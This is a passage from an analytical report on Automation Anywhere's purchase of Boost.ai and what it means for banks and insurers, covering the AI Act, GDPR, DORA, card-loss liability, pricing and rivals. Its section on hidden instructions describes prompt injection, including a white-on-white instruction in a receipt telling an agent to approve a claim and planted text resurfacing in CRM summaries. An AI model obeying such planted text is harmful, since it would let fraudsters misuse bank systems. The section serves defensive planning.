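Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. It has applied to systems at every risk level since 2 August 2026, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Goodwin. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, postponed other duties but not this one. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

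The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. For a standard Boost.ai assistant this would usually be Boost.ai, but a bank can become a provider too. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines (2026) give the example of a company that modifies an existing generative AI system, perhaps with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. A bank that trains Boost.ai's software on its own customers' questions and brands the assistant as its own may come close to this. The contract should settle which company is responsible for the notice.

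The duty does not apply if a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI. A bank would be unwise to rely on this exception for a telephone assistant with a natural voice. The guidelines exclude simple rule-based replies, but Boost.ai's intent engine uses trained neural networks, so the duty probably applies even when people have written every answer.

The European Commission expects phone calls handled by AI to start with a spoken statement saying so. Playing a tone, calling the software an "assistant" or mentioning AI only in the terms and conditions is not enough. One clear notice will usually do, but the Commission thinks reminders are likely to be necessary where people are more easily misled, such as in financial advice, insurance and complaints.

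Automation Anywhere's agents mostly work out of the customer's sight, and the guidelines do not cover exchanges between machines whose output is not meant to reach a person. But an agent that writes to the customer directly should disclose that it is AI and on whose behalf it is acting. Under the guidelines, agents should also identify themselves at key steps to the people who instruct them. An employee who authorises a refund should therefore be able to see that an agent prepared the request.

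Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text and audio in a form that other software can detect. This probably covers synthetic voices and replies that an LLM writes, but not an approved script that appears word for word in a chat. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply. That deadline was eight days after the Boost.ai deal closed, so a bank should ask how both products now mark their output. The maximum fine for a large company that breaches Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

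### Card service is not credit scoring

The AI Act sets much heavier duties, including risk management, technical documentation and human oversight, for uses it classes as high-risk. The table applies the list of high-risk uses, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), to tasks a bank or insurer might automate.

| Task | High-risk? | Why |
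|---|---|---|
| Block or replace a lost card | No | The list does not include it |
| Confirm by voice that a caller is the customer | No | The Act exempts systems that only confirm a claimed identity |
| Look for signs of card fraud | No | The credit-scoring category exempts fraud detection |
| Check a claim for a stolen laptop | No | The insurance category covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies |
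| Assess whether a person is likely to repay a loan | Yes | This is an assessment of creditworthiness |
| Set the price of a person's life insurance | Yes | The list names life and health insurance pricing |
| Detect anger in a caller's voice | Yes | This is emotion recognition from biometric data |

A bank could overlook the last row, because measuring callers' moods may look like ordinary quality control. The Act's definition requires biometric data, so software that looks for angry words in a transcript probably falls outside it.

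The duties for the high-risk uses in the table apply from 2 December 2027. They apply to a system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that replaces the LLM inside a credit tool in 2028 would have to consider whether that is a significant design change.

One conversation can include both kinds of task. A customer who has just replaced a lost credit card may ask for a higher limit. The assistant can record the request, but if it also judges whether the customer can afford the increase, it is probably assessing creditworthiness. The bank would be safer sending such requests to a separate process with its own controls. There, the bank can also tell the customer that high-risk AI is involved in the decision, as the Act will require.

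### Decisions without a person

The postponement does not affect the GDPR. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If a bank relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the customer give their view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

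Blocking a card at a customer's request is probably outside Article 22, because the customer made the decision and the software carried it out. Article 22 is much more likely to cover software that closes an account on suspicion of fraud or rejects an insurance claim.

Article 22 may still apply even if an employee approves every decision the software makes. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Similar reasoning could apply to an insurer whose employee clicks to approve each rejection. Someone who reviews 200 rejections in a working day has just over two minutes for each, which leaves little time to read a police report.

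The European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in November 2025, in a bill separate from the AI omnibus. A bank should check the current text before designing a process around the exceptions.

### Depending on a supplier with a new owner

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU since 17 January 2025. Under DORA, these firms can use outside technology suppliers but remain fully responsible for their legal duties. They must keep a register of their technology contracts. Those contracts must state, among other things, where the supplier processes data, how it helps after an incident and when the customer can terminate.

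If a service supports a "critical or important" function, the bank also needs audit rights and a tested exit plan. A chat assistant that serves as the main way to report a lost card might meet this description, because payment law requires banks to take such reports at all times, while one that only gives out opening hours would not. A staffed phone line would make the bank less dependent on the assistant and give it somewhere to send customers during an outage.

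Two DORA requirements are directly relevant to the acquisition. Contracts must let a bank or insurer terminate if monitoring reveals circumstances that could affect the service, including material changes in the supplier's situation. A change of owner does not automatically meet that test, but it is a good reason to review the contract. Firms must also assess the risk of buying several important services from the same supplier or from closely connected ones. Because of the acquisition, a bank that bought Boost.ai's assistants and Automation Anywhere's bots separately must now treat the two contracts as connected.

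Switching to a competitor's product would take time. Suppose a bank has 1,250 intents and can export all of them with their sample sentences and replies. If one employee needs 15 minutes to check each intent in the new product, the checking alone takes about eight working weeks. The bank should test an export while it is on good terms with the vendor and find out whether another product can read the files.

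A bank or insurer should also ask for notice before either supplier changes the AI models, the subcontractors or the location of its data. Banks that run Boost.ai's assistants with UiPath's bots also need a commitment that the connection will keep working.

### How much of this applies in Norway?

Norway is outside the EU but adopts much of its law as a member of the European Economic Area (EEA). Each law must first be added to the EEA Agreement. As of mid-2026, the AI Act had not been added, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU legislation.

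| Rule | In the EU | In Norway |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: telling people about AI | Since 2 August 2026 | Not yet law |
| AI Act: credit scoring and other listed high-risk uses | From 2 December 2027 | Not yet law |
| GDPR, including Article 22 | Since May 2018 | Since July 2018 |
| DORA | Since January 2025 | Since July 2025 |

The Norwegian government hopes to present an AI bill in spring 2027, according to Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026). The minister responsible, Karianne Tung, said the timing depends partly on negotiations with the EU. The government has already chosen the communications authority, Nkom, to supervise the AI rules, while Datatilsynet handles data protection, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Norway*.

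According to Digi.no, Norwegian companies still have to follow the AI Act when their systems are for use in the EU. Boost.ai therefore has to meet Article 50 for an assistant at a Swedish bank, but a Norwegian savings bank with only Norwegian customers has no such duty yet. Since Boost.ai has to build the notice Article 50 requires anyway, the savings bank would gain little by leaving it out.

### Who pays after a card is lost?

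Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a bank must give customers a way to report a lost card at any time, free of charge, and must prevent any use of the card after the report. If the customer asks, the bank must also provide the means to prove, for 18 months afterwards, that they made the report.

Until a customer reports a lost or stolen card, they may have to bear up to €50 of the resulting losses. They normally pay nothing if they could not have noticed the loss before the payment, but may have to pay the full amount if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. For payments made after the report, the customer pays nothing unless they acted fraudulently. The same applies if the bank failed to provide a proper way to report the loss.

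Suppose a thief spends €400 on a stolen card before the customer messages the bank's assistant at 14:02. The assistant mistakes "I've lost my wallet" for a question about lost property, and the thief spends another €900 before an employee blocks the card at 16:00. If the message counts as the report, the customer owes at most €50 and the bank bears the rest, at least €1,250. A bank that invites customers to report lost cards in its chat would have difficulty arguing that the message did not count because the software misread it. The bank should record the time of the first message and the time of the block.

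Norway's Financial Contracts Act follows the same approach, normally limiting the customer's share to 450 kroner, or to 12,000 kroner in most cases of gross negligence. EU negotiators reached a provisional agreement in November 2025 on a regulation to replace much of PSD2, so a bank should confirm which rules will apply when its system goes live.

In the US, Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers, and a customer's liability for unauthorised transfers depends on how quickly they report the problem. Customers who report a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it owe no more than $50. After that, the limit is generally $500. Customers who don't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of receiving the statement that shows it can be liable for later transfers that a timely report would have prevented. Credit cards have a separate limit of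 $50.

Regulation E also treats a customer as having given notice once they have taken the steps reasonably necessary to inform the bank, whether or not a particular employee receives the information. The rule predates LLMs, but it suggests that an American bank would also struggle to blame its software for missing a customer's report.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Customers can also lose money because they believed what an assistant told them. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and then applied. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy.

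In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline had in effect argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The customer, Moffatt, received about C$812, including interest and fees.

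The decision does not bind courts, even in Canada, and the sum was small. But a bank would find it hard to avoid the same reasoning, because customers have even less reason to think the assistant in their banking app speaks for someone else. A disclaimer that the AI can make mistakes might help in some cases, but probably not if the assistant tells a customer their card is blocked when it isn't.

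German courts have since taken a similar view of automated statements. Two weeks after *Moffatt*, the Regional Court in Kiel held a business information service responsible for a false entry about a company's finances that the service's software had produced without human involvement. In September 2025 the Regional Court in Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction against the AI company xAI over a false claim its chatbot, Grok, made about the campaign group Campact. Both German cases concerned false statements about organisations rather than advice to customers, and none of the three cases involved software that changed a customer's account. It is therefore less clear how a court would divide the loss between a bank and its supplier. That will depend largely on their contract, including any limit on the supplier's liability.

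### Impersonators and hidden instructions

An assistant that can act on accounts is a target for criminals. A caller may have a customer's date of birth and address from an old data breach, and can use AI to imitate the customer's voice from a short recording. The caller can also keep trying, because the software won't detect repeated calls unless someone has designed it to count them.

The usual defence is strong customer authentication, which needs at least two independent proofs from different categories: something the customer knows, has or is. A PIN and an approved phone would qualify. PSD2 generally requires this for online account access, electronic payments and other remote actions that carry a risk of fraud. Changing an address before a new card goes out could well be such an action.

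Hidden instructions work because an LLM receives the developer's instructions and the text it has to process through the same channel, so it can follow instructions in the text as if they came from the developer. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. A fraudster might submit an insurance claim with a receipt that includes an instruction to treat the claim as complete, written in white text on a white background. An employee who opens the receipt wouldn't see the instruction, but the agent would read it.

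The instruction can also take effect later. When an LLM summarises a conversation for the CRM, the summary may include a sentence that a fraudster planted in the chat. Another agent may read that record a week later and treat the sentence as if it came from the bank. Customer text therefore remains untrusted after it enters the bank's systems.

Filters catch some of these attempts, and Boost.ai's guardrails may help. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely. A bank should assume that some attacks will work, and should limit what the agent can do when one does. For example, the agent that reads receipts could have no access to payments. It could pass on only a date, an amount and a policy number, which ordinary code would compare with the claims system.

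### What the safeguards cost

The two companies document many of the necessary controls, but the customer has to set up most of them. Controls that span both products are less clear.

| Safeguard | Main protection | Cost | What the companies document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong authentication | Stops callers who have only stolen personal details | A minute or so per request, and trouble for customers who have lost their phone | Boost.ai has links to authentication services |
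| Narrow permissions | Limit what a deceived or faulty agent can reach | More set-up, and more handovers when a request covers several subjects | Automation Anywhere restricts access to stored passwords; Boost.ai can divide work among agents with separate access |
| Transaction limits | Cap the loss from one mistake or fraud | Delays for genuine large requests | Automation Anywhere's processes can include if/else rules, for which the bank sets the amounts |
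| Human approval | Catches unusual cases that pass the fixed rules | Waiting time and wages | Automation Anywhere offers approval steps; Boost.ai can pass a conversation to an employee |
| Logs | Help people find, prove and correct mistakes | Storage, and another collection of personal data to protect | Automation Anywhere keeps audit logs; a shared log with Boost.ai is unconfirmed |

Human approval is the most expensive of these if a bank requires it for every change. Suppose software prepares 1,000 account changes a day and an employee needs four minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take about 67 hours a day, enough to require nine full-time employees. If fixed rules sent only the riskiest 5% to a person, review would take just over three hours. The rules might select large payments, new recipients and card orders that closely follow a change of address.

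Limits need to cover totals as well as single transactions. A limit of €500 per refund does little to stop a fraudster who can request twenty refunds in an afternoon, so the bank also needs a limit per customer per day. It should set another for the whole system, because a faulty rule could send a permitted amount to thousands of customers. At €50 each, 4,000 mistaken refunds would cost €200,000 without breaching the €500 limit.

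## Why buy a second conversational AI company about a year after the first?

Boost.ai is the second conversational AI company Automation Anywhere has bought in about a year. The first was Aisera, of Santa Clara, California, whose software handles employees' requests to IT, HR and other office services. Mergr's *Automation Anywhere Acquires Aisera* dates the purchase to 4 November 2025. Automation Anywhere announced that it had acquired Aisera, but Aisera's chief executive, Abhi Maheshwari, wrote of a "definitive agreement" to be acquired, so the deal may have closed later.

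Aisera brought more than 100 AI engineers, a large team compared with Boost.ai's total staff of 135 in 2023. The stated aim was an "Autonomous Enterprise", in which AI agents automate or assist with up to 80% of the work. The word "assist" makes this target loose, since asking an AI model to shorten an email would count towards it.

In the same announcement, Automation Anywhere said that its platform and Aisera's could together deliver complete automation, from understanding a request in ordinary language to taking action across thousands of systems, for customers as well as employees. It gave almost the same reason for buying Boost.ai a year later, which makes the second purchase harder to explain. Either buying Aisera did not give the company everything it needed to do this, or it had other reasons for buying Boost.ai.

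### What does Boost.ai add?

The two products do similar things for different people.

| | Aisera | Boost.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Main users | Employees who need help from IT, personnel, procurement or finance | Customers of banks, insurers and public bodies |
| Other users | Companies' customers | Employees, such as those of the credit union MSUFCU |
| Industries | Large companies in many industries | Mainly regulated ones |
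| Home region | United States | Nordic countries |
| Languages | Several, but the deal announcements give no number | More than 36 |
| Voice | Absent from the deal announcements | Three ways to handle phone calls |

The voice row is weaker evidence than it looks, because a press release can leave out some of a product's features. Still, Automation Anywhere made voice a main selling point of the Boost.ai deal but not of the Aisera deal. Voice matters to banks because many of their customers still phone.

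The research firm IDC also places Aisera's strength on the employee side. In May 2026 it named Aisera a leader in conversational AI for "back-office use cases", according to Automation Anywhere's *Press room*. But IDC had also named Aisera a leader among general-purpose conversational AI platforms in 2025, so the back-office label may reflect how IDC divides the market more than any limit of the software.

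Aisera and Boost.ai overlap in customer service. Automation Anywhere now owns two platforms that a company could use to build a customer assistant, and two engineering teams that could improve the same features. A bank has reason to ask which platform will get the larger development budget. Aisera's customers were promised that their platform and support teams would stay intact, and Automation Anywhere was still using the Aisera name six months later. That's mildly reassuring, though most bank software contracts last longer than six months.

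Boost.ai's clearest contribution is experience with banks. It has spent ten years working on the questions bank customers ask, and its software lets a bank's lawyers set the exact wording of sensitive replies. Automation Anywhere could have built a voice product with Aisera's engineers, but winning customers such as Nordea and DNB would have taken much longer.

### Charging for completed work

Suppliers of business software have traditionally charged for each user, or "seat". If AI agents do more of the work, fewer employees need to log in, and the supplier loses revenue even though its customer gets as much done as before. When Automation Anywhere bought Aisera, Shukla, its chief executive, claimed that companies would need up to 40% fewer seats in the software that manages IT requests. He added that Automation Anywhere charges for the work done rather than for each seat.

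Outcome-based pricing means charging for completed work instead of user licences. As an example with invented prices, suppose a company has 100 customer service employees, each with a licence that costs $150 a month. It then buys an AI agent at $1 per completed request and cancels 40 licences.

| | Licences only | With 60,000 completed requests a year | With 90,000 completed requests a year |
|---|---|---|---|
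| Licences | $180,000 | $108,000 | $108,000 |
| Completed requests | $0 | $60,000 | $90,000 |
| Total | $180,000 | $168,000 | $198,000 |

The company saves money on software as long as the agent completes fewer than 72,000 requests a year. Above that, it spends more on software, but the agent does more work. The company may still accept the higher bill, because wages cost far more than licences. If each employee costs $50,000 a year, the 40 people who no longer need a licence cost $2 million, while their licences cost $72,000. Much of the appeal for suppliers is that they can base their prices on a customer's wage bill instead of its software budget.

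The hard part is agreeing on what counts as an outcome. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* gives examples such as a resolved conversation, a prevented cancellation or an additional sale. Sierra usually charges nothing if the conversation is unresolved. But My AskAI's *What is Outcome-Based Pricing?* points out that the industry has no standard definition. Salesforce's agents, for example, have cost $2 per conversation, whatever the result. If they resolve half of the conversations, the customer pays $4 for each one resolved.

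Counting silent customers as resolved can by itself double a bill. At $1 per resolution, the Outlearn conversations described earlier would cost $13,299 without them and $27,341 with them.

It can also be hard to tell which results the agent caused. Suppose 100 customers ask a bank to close their accounts, and 30 change their minds after talking to an AI agent. If 20 of them would have stayed anyway, the agent saved 10 accounts, but the supplier may bill for 30. The bank can only discover this by sending some customers through the ordinary process and comparing the results. Credit for shared work is hard to divide too. If the agent blocks a lost card but an employee has to correct the address before the new one goes out, the bank and the supplier could reasonably disagree about whether the agent completed the request.

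Siena, which sells customer service agents, quotes an operations manager who spends five hours a week arguing with a supplier about what counts as resolved. It also argues that suppliers neglect requests that need some human help, because they earn nothing for doing most of the work. Siena has an interest in defending its own way of charging, but both problems follow from paying only for resolved requests. Intercom takes the opposite view and chose outcome-based pricing for its agent Fin. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Intercom's representatives recall that in early 2023 customers hesitated to pay for something that might not work. Paying only for results removed that worry, and customers could review what Fin had resolved.

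"Work done" can also mean mere activity. The SaaS CFO, a website about software finance, warns against calling a charge for usage, such as messages or workflow runs, "outcome-based". Automation Anywhere charges for runs under its standard licence for AI agents, so by this definition the licence is usage-based. The company also signs outcome-based contracts, so a bank should check which kind it is being offered.

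The acquisition makes more sense given how suppliers can charge. A supplier that only handles a bank's customer conversations can charge for each question it answers. If it can also change the bank's records, it can charge for each card it replaces and check the card system to prove that the replacement happened. The price per card could be much higher than the price per question.

### What the company reports about its finances

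Automation Anywhere is private and chooses which results to publish. On 18 December 2025 it said in a release that AI made up more than 70% of total bookings, the value of contracts customers signed during the quarter. In April 2026 it reported that AI-powered products made up 61% of software bookings in its fourth quarter. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of all bookings and the second a share of software bookings alone, so they don't show whether AI's share fell.

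Neither percentage means that most of the company's revenue comes from AI. Bookings leave out older contracts that are still running, many of them presumably for conventional bots. *Automation Anywhere in 2026*, a Stanford business school case (Joshi and Burgelman, 2026), blurs the distinction between bookings and revenue by describing AI bookings as over 70% of "total business". It is also unclear how much AI a product needs to count, so a bot that uses a model to read one field on an invoice might qualify.

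Automation Anywhere's results, published on 2 July 2026, included the largest outcome-based deal in its history. Shukla said that ARR and revenue from the deal "will follow deployment milestones", so the company won't earn most of the money until the software is working, and may earn little if the project stalls. The company didn't disclose the customer or the value, so the deal shows that one large organisation will accept this kind of contract, but not that such contracts are profitable.

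According to the July release, the number of customers with more than $1 million in ARR grew by 25%, and the ARR from those customers grew by 27%. Average ARR per customer in this group therefore rose by only about 2% (1.27 / 1.25), so most of the group's growth came from customers passing the $1 million mark. Newcomers just above the mark pull the average down, so long-standing customers may have increased their spending by more than 2%.

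The company reported "double-digit" growth in overall ARR and revenue, which could mean 10% or 40%. In April it also reported its tenth consecutive profitable quarter, using an adjusted measure that leaves out some costs. The releases don't give revenue, ARR or profit in dollars, and it's unclear how much of the 2026 growth came from customers Aisera already had. The July results cover a quarter that ended months before the Boost.ai deal closed, so they don't reflect its effect.

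UiPath, which is listed on the stock market, has to publish much more. Dina (2026), in *UiPath ARR to pass $2B as AI needs ‘exactness, governance, and trust’*, reports its results for the quarter that ended on 31 October 2026:

| UiPath's measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $461 million, up 12% |
| ARR | $1.998 billion, up 12% |
| Operating income under standard accounting rules | $80 million |
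| Adjusted operating income | $133 million |
| Spending by existing customers | Up 8% on a year earlier |
| Cash and marketable securities | $1.406 billion |

An adjusted profit should be read with caution, because a company can report one while making a loss on the standard measure. UiPath's adjusted income is two-thirds higher than its standard income. Automation Anywhere says only that it makes an adjusted profit and doesn't publish the amount.

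UiPath's growth also suggests that RPA companies aren't buying AI firms to escape a collapsing business. Its ARR was $1.938 billion a quarter earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *UiPath Q2 FY27* (2026), and the October figure slightly exceeded the company's forecast. Customers are still buying automation, though UiPath's 12% growth is modest compared with that of the newest AI companies.

### Other deals that join conversation and action

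Several larger companies had already made similar purchases.

| Buyer | Company bought | Announced | Price | What the deal combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | Moveworks | March 2025 | $2.85 billion | An assistant for employees with software that manages IT requests |
| NICE | Cognigy | July 2025 | About $955 million | Chat and voice agents with call-centre software |
| Workday | Sana | September 2025 | About $1.1 billion | AI search, training and agents with personnel and finance records |
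| Automation Anywhere | Aisera | November 2025 | Undisclosed | Self-service agents for employees with bots and orchestration |
| HCLSoftware | Robotiq.ai | September 2026 | Undisclosed | An AI-agent platform with RPA |
| Automation Anywhere | Boost.ai | Completed November 2026 | Undisclosed | Customer chat and voice with bots and orchestration |

NICE's purchase of Cognigy is the closest comparison for Boost.ai, because Cognigy, a German company, also sells chat and voice agents for customer service. HCLSoftware's planned purchase of Robotiq.ai, a Croatian maker of RPA software, runs in the other direction. *HCLSoftware plans Robotiq.ai deal to connect AI agents with older business systems* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the Indian-owned buyer already had an AI-agent platform and wanted Robotiq.ai to carry out work inside business applications. The two companies expected to complete the deal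 in November. Buyers that started from opposite ends have therefore concluded that they need both AI agents and automation software, which supports Automation Anywhere's argument about what customers want but also means that the combination is no longer unusual.

ServiceNow and Workday own the systems that hold the records, so their assistants can change an IT request or an employee's leave without another supplier's permission. Automation Anywhere works in other companies' systems, and those companies can restrict its access. In May 2025, for example, Salesforce changed the terms for its messaging product Slack to stop other companies from copying messages in bulk through its API. Bots that use the screen depend less on an API, but a supplier can forbid them in its terms too.

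The advantage ends when a request leaves the owner's system. Replacing a card, for example, may involve a core banking system from one supplier, a CRM from another and a card processor's website. In *Platform-native Automation Threatens RPA*, the research firm Sacra considers Automation Anywhere strongest where work spans many old and new systems, but warns that Microsoft and Salesforce are adding agents to products that employees already use, which removes some of the need for a separate bot.

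### Sierra, Salesforce and the AI laboratories

Automation Anywhere says the deal lets it compete with both big software suppliers and "AI-native" companies, which built their products around AI models from the start. The most prominent of these in customer service is Sierra, co-founded by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce.

On 23 November 2026, the day before the Boost.ai deal closed, Sierra announced that it was raising $1.75 billion at a valuation of $30 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents*, reports that the valuation had almost doubled since May. The $1.75 billion is roughly a hundred times Boost.ai's 2023 revenue. The headline of Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026) uses the same image that Shukla used for Boost.ai a day later.

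Sacra estimates that Sierra's ARR doubled from $200 million in May to $400 million in October. Sierra therefore added an average of about $40 million a month, twice the $20 million UiPath averaged in its latest quarter. Investors value Sierra at $30 billion, about 75 times its ARR, so they expect this growth to continue for years. The valuation is better evidence of those expectations than of how well Sierra's agents work.

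Sierra also competes for the same work as Boost.ai. Voice had overtaken text as Sierra's main channel by October 2025, according to Sacra, and the company's new customers include Spain's Banco Santander. Nicastro reports in *Sierra Raises $950M at $15B Valuation, Eyes Transformation Beyond Customer Support* that by May 2026 Sierra customers' agents had moved beyond password resets to tasks such as mortgage origination. An AI-native company is therefore not necessarily limited to answering questions, contrary to what the "Autonomy Gap" implies.

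Salesforce is far larger than any of these companies. Salesforce (2025) reported revenue of $10.3 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2025, more than twenty times UiPath's revenue a year later. It also said that Agentforce, its product for AI agents, had processed more than 3.2 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that an LLM reads and writes. That measures volume and doesn't show how many customers got what they needed. Salesforce's main advantage is that many companies already keep their customer records in its CRM. It is both a rival and an investor, since its investment arm led a funding round in Automation Anywhere in 2019.

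The AI laboratories are Automation Anywhere's suppliers, partners and competitors. Automation Anywhere announced a collaboration with OpenAI in early 2026, and OpenAI is also a partner in EnterpriseClaw, a product for running and controlling AI agents that Automation Anywhere introduced that May. But in February OpenAI launched its own platform, Frontier, on which companies can build and manage agents that work with their existing systems. A bank could buy such a platform directly instead of going through Automation Anywhere.

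The laboratories' models can also use screens. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing, and models have become much better at this since. Screen use was RPA's main technical advantage in old systems without APIs. A conventional bot is still better for a step that a bank repeats thousands of times, because it is cheap to run and does the same thing every time. Its advantage is smaller when the screens change often or the cases vary.

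### Which explanation fits best?

The best-supported explanation is that Automation Anywhere bought Boost.ai to fill a gap in what it could sell. Aisera was strongest at serving employees, while Boost.ai offered voice, approved wording and years of experience serving banks' customers. The main objection is that Automation Anywhere had already claimed to serve customers with Aisera's agents. The gap may therefore have been more in credibility than in technology, since a bank choosing software for its customers will ask which other banks use it.

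Boost.ai's existing revenue was probably a smaller attraction. Its 2023 revenue of €15 million averages less than €30,000 for each of the more than 500 organisations that used its software in January 2024. Some of those organisations may share a contract, as small savings banks often do, and prices may have risen since. Even so, Automation Anywhere tracks how many of its customers each bring in over $1 million in annual recurring revenue, so it would see Boost.ai's banks mainly as organisations that could buy much more.

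Those banks are mostly in Europe, which makes regional expansion a plausible second motive. In June 2026 Automation Anywhere (2026) appointed Srikanth Iyengar to lead growth in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The appointment fits this motive, but companies fill such posts regularly. At the company's conference a month earlier, co-founder Ankur Kothari discussed international growth, but the summary of Techstrong TV's *Ankur Kothari on Automation Anywhere’s Global Expansion and Agentic AI Growth* highlights India rather than Europe. Automation Anywhere may have wanted Boost.ai's product regardless of where the company was based.

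Automation Anywhere emphasises competition. The headline of its release about the deal includes "Challenges SaaS Giants", meaning large suppliers of software that customers rent over the internet. The company does face competitive pressure, but Sierra's latest funding cannot have prompted the purchase, because the agreement with Boost.ai was already public by then. Competition also explains only why Automation Anywhere would want a conversational product, not why it chose Boost.ai's.

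Boost.ai's owners had their own reasons to sell. Nordic Capital had held its stake for more than five and a half years, and private equity firms commonly sell within four to seven. Boost.ai would also have needed a great deal of money to keep up with Sierra. Neither Nordic Capital nor Boost.ai has said that either factor led to the sale, and it is unclear whether Nordic Capital sold its whole stake. Nordic Capital's timetable can explain why Boost.ai was available in 2026, but not why Automation Anywhere was the buyer.

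### Would banks rather buy from two suppliers?

According to Sacra, Automation Anywhere is strongest with organisations that run many different systems. Such organisations are used to combining suppliers and may prefer to choose the best product for each job. Gartner rates Boost.ai as a leader in conversational AI, and rated Automation Anywhere as a leader in RPA in 2025. But in its first assessment of orchestration platforms, published the same year, Gartner placed Automation Anywhere among the "Visionaries", a category for companies whose plans it rates more highly than their ability to carry them out. A bank that followed Gartner's ratings might keep Boost.ai's assistants and buy its orchestration platform from another supplier.

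Buying bots and an assistant from separate suppliers also gives a bank more bargaining power. If the price of bots rises, the bank can replace them without retraining its assistant, and common standards such as MCP make connecting the two easier than it was five years ago. DORA's rules on relying on one supplier are another reason to buy them separately.

The best argument for buying both products from one supplier is that responsibility for failures is clear. This matters most under outcome-based pricing, where a bank pays only for completed work, such as each card replaced. If the products come from two suppliers, neither is likely to accept those terms, because the result depends partly on a competitor's software. A bank that wants outcome-based pricing will therefore find it easier to buy both from Automation Anywhere, while a bank willing to pay separately for conversations and bot runs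 has less reason to switch.
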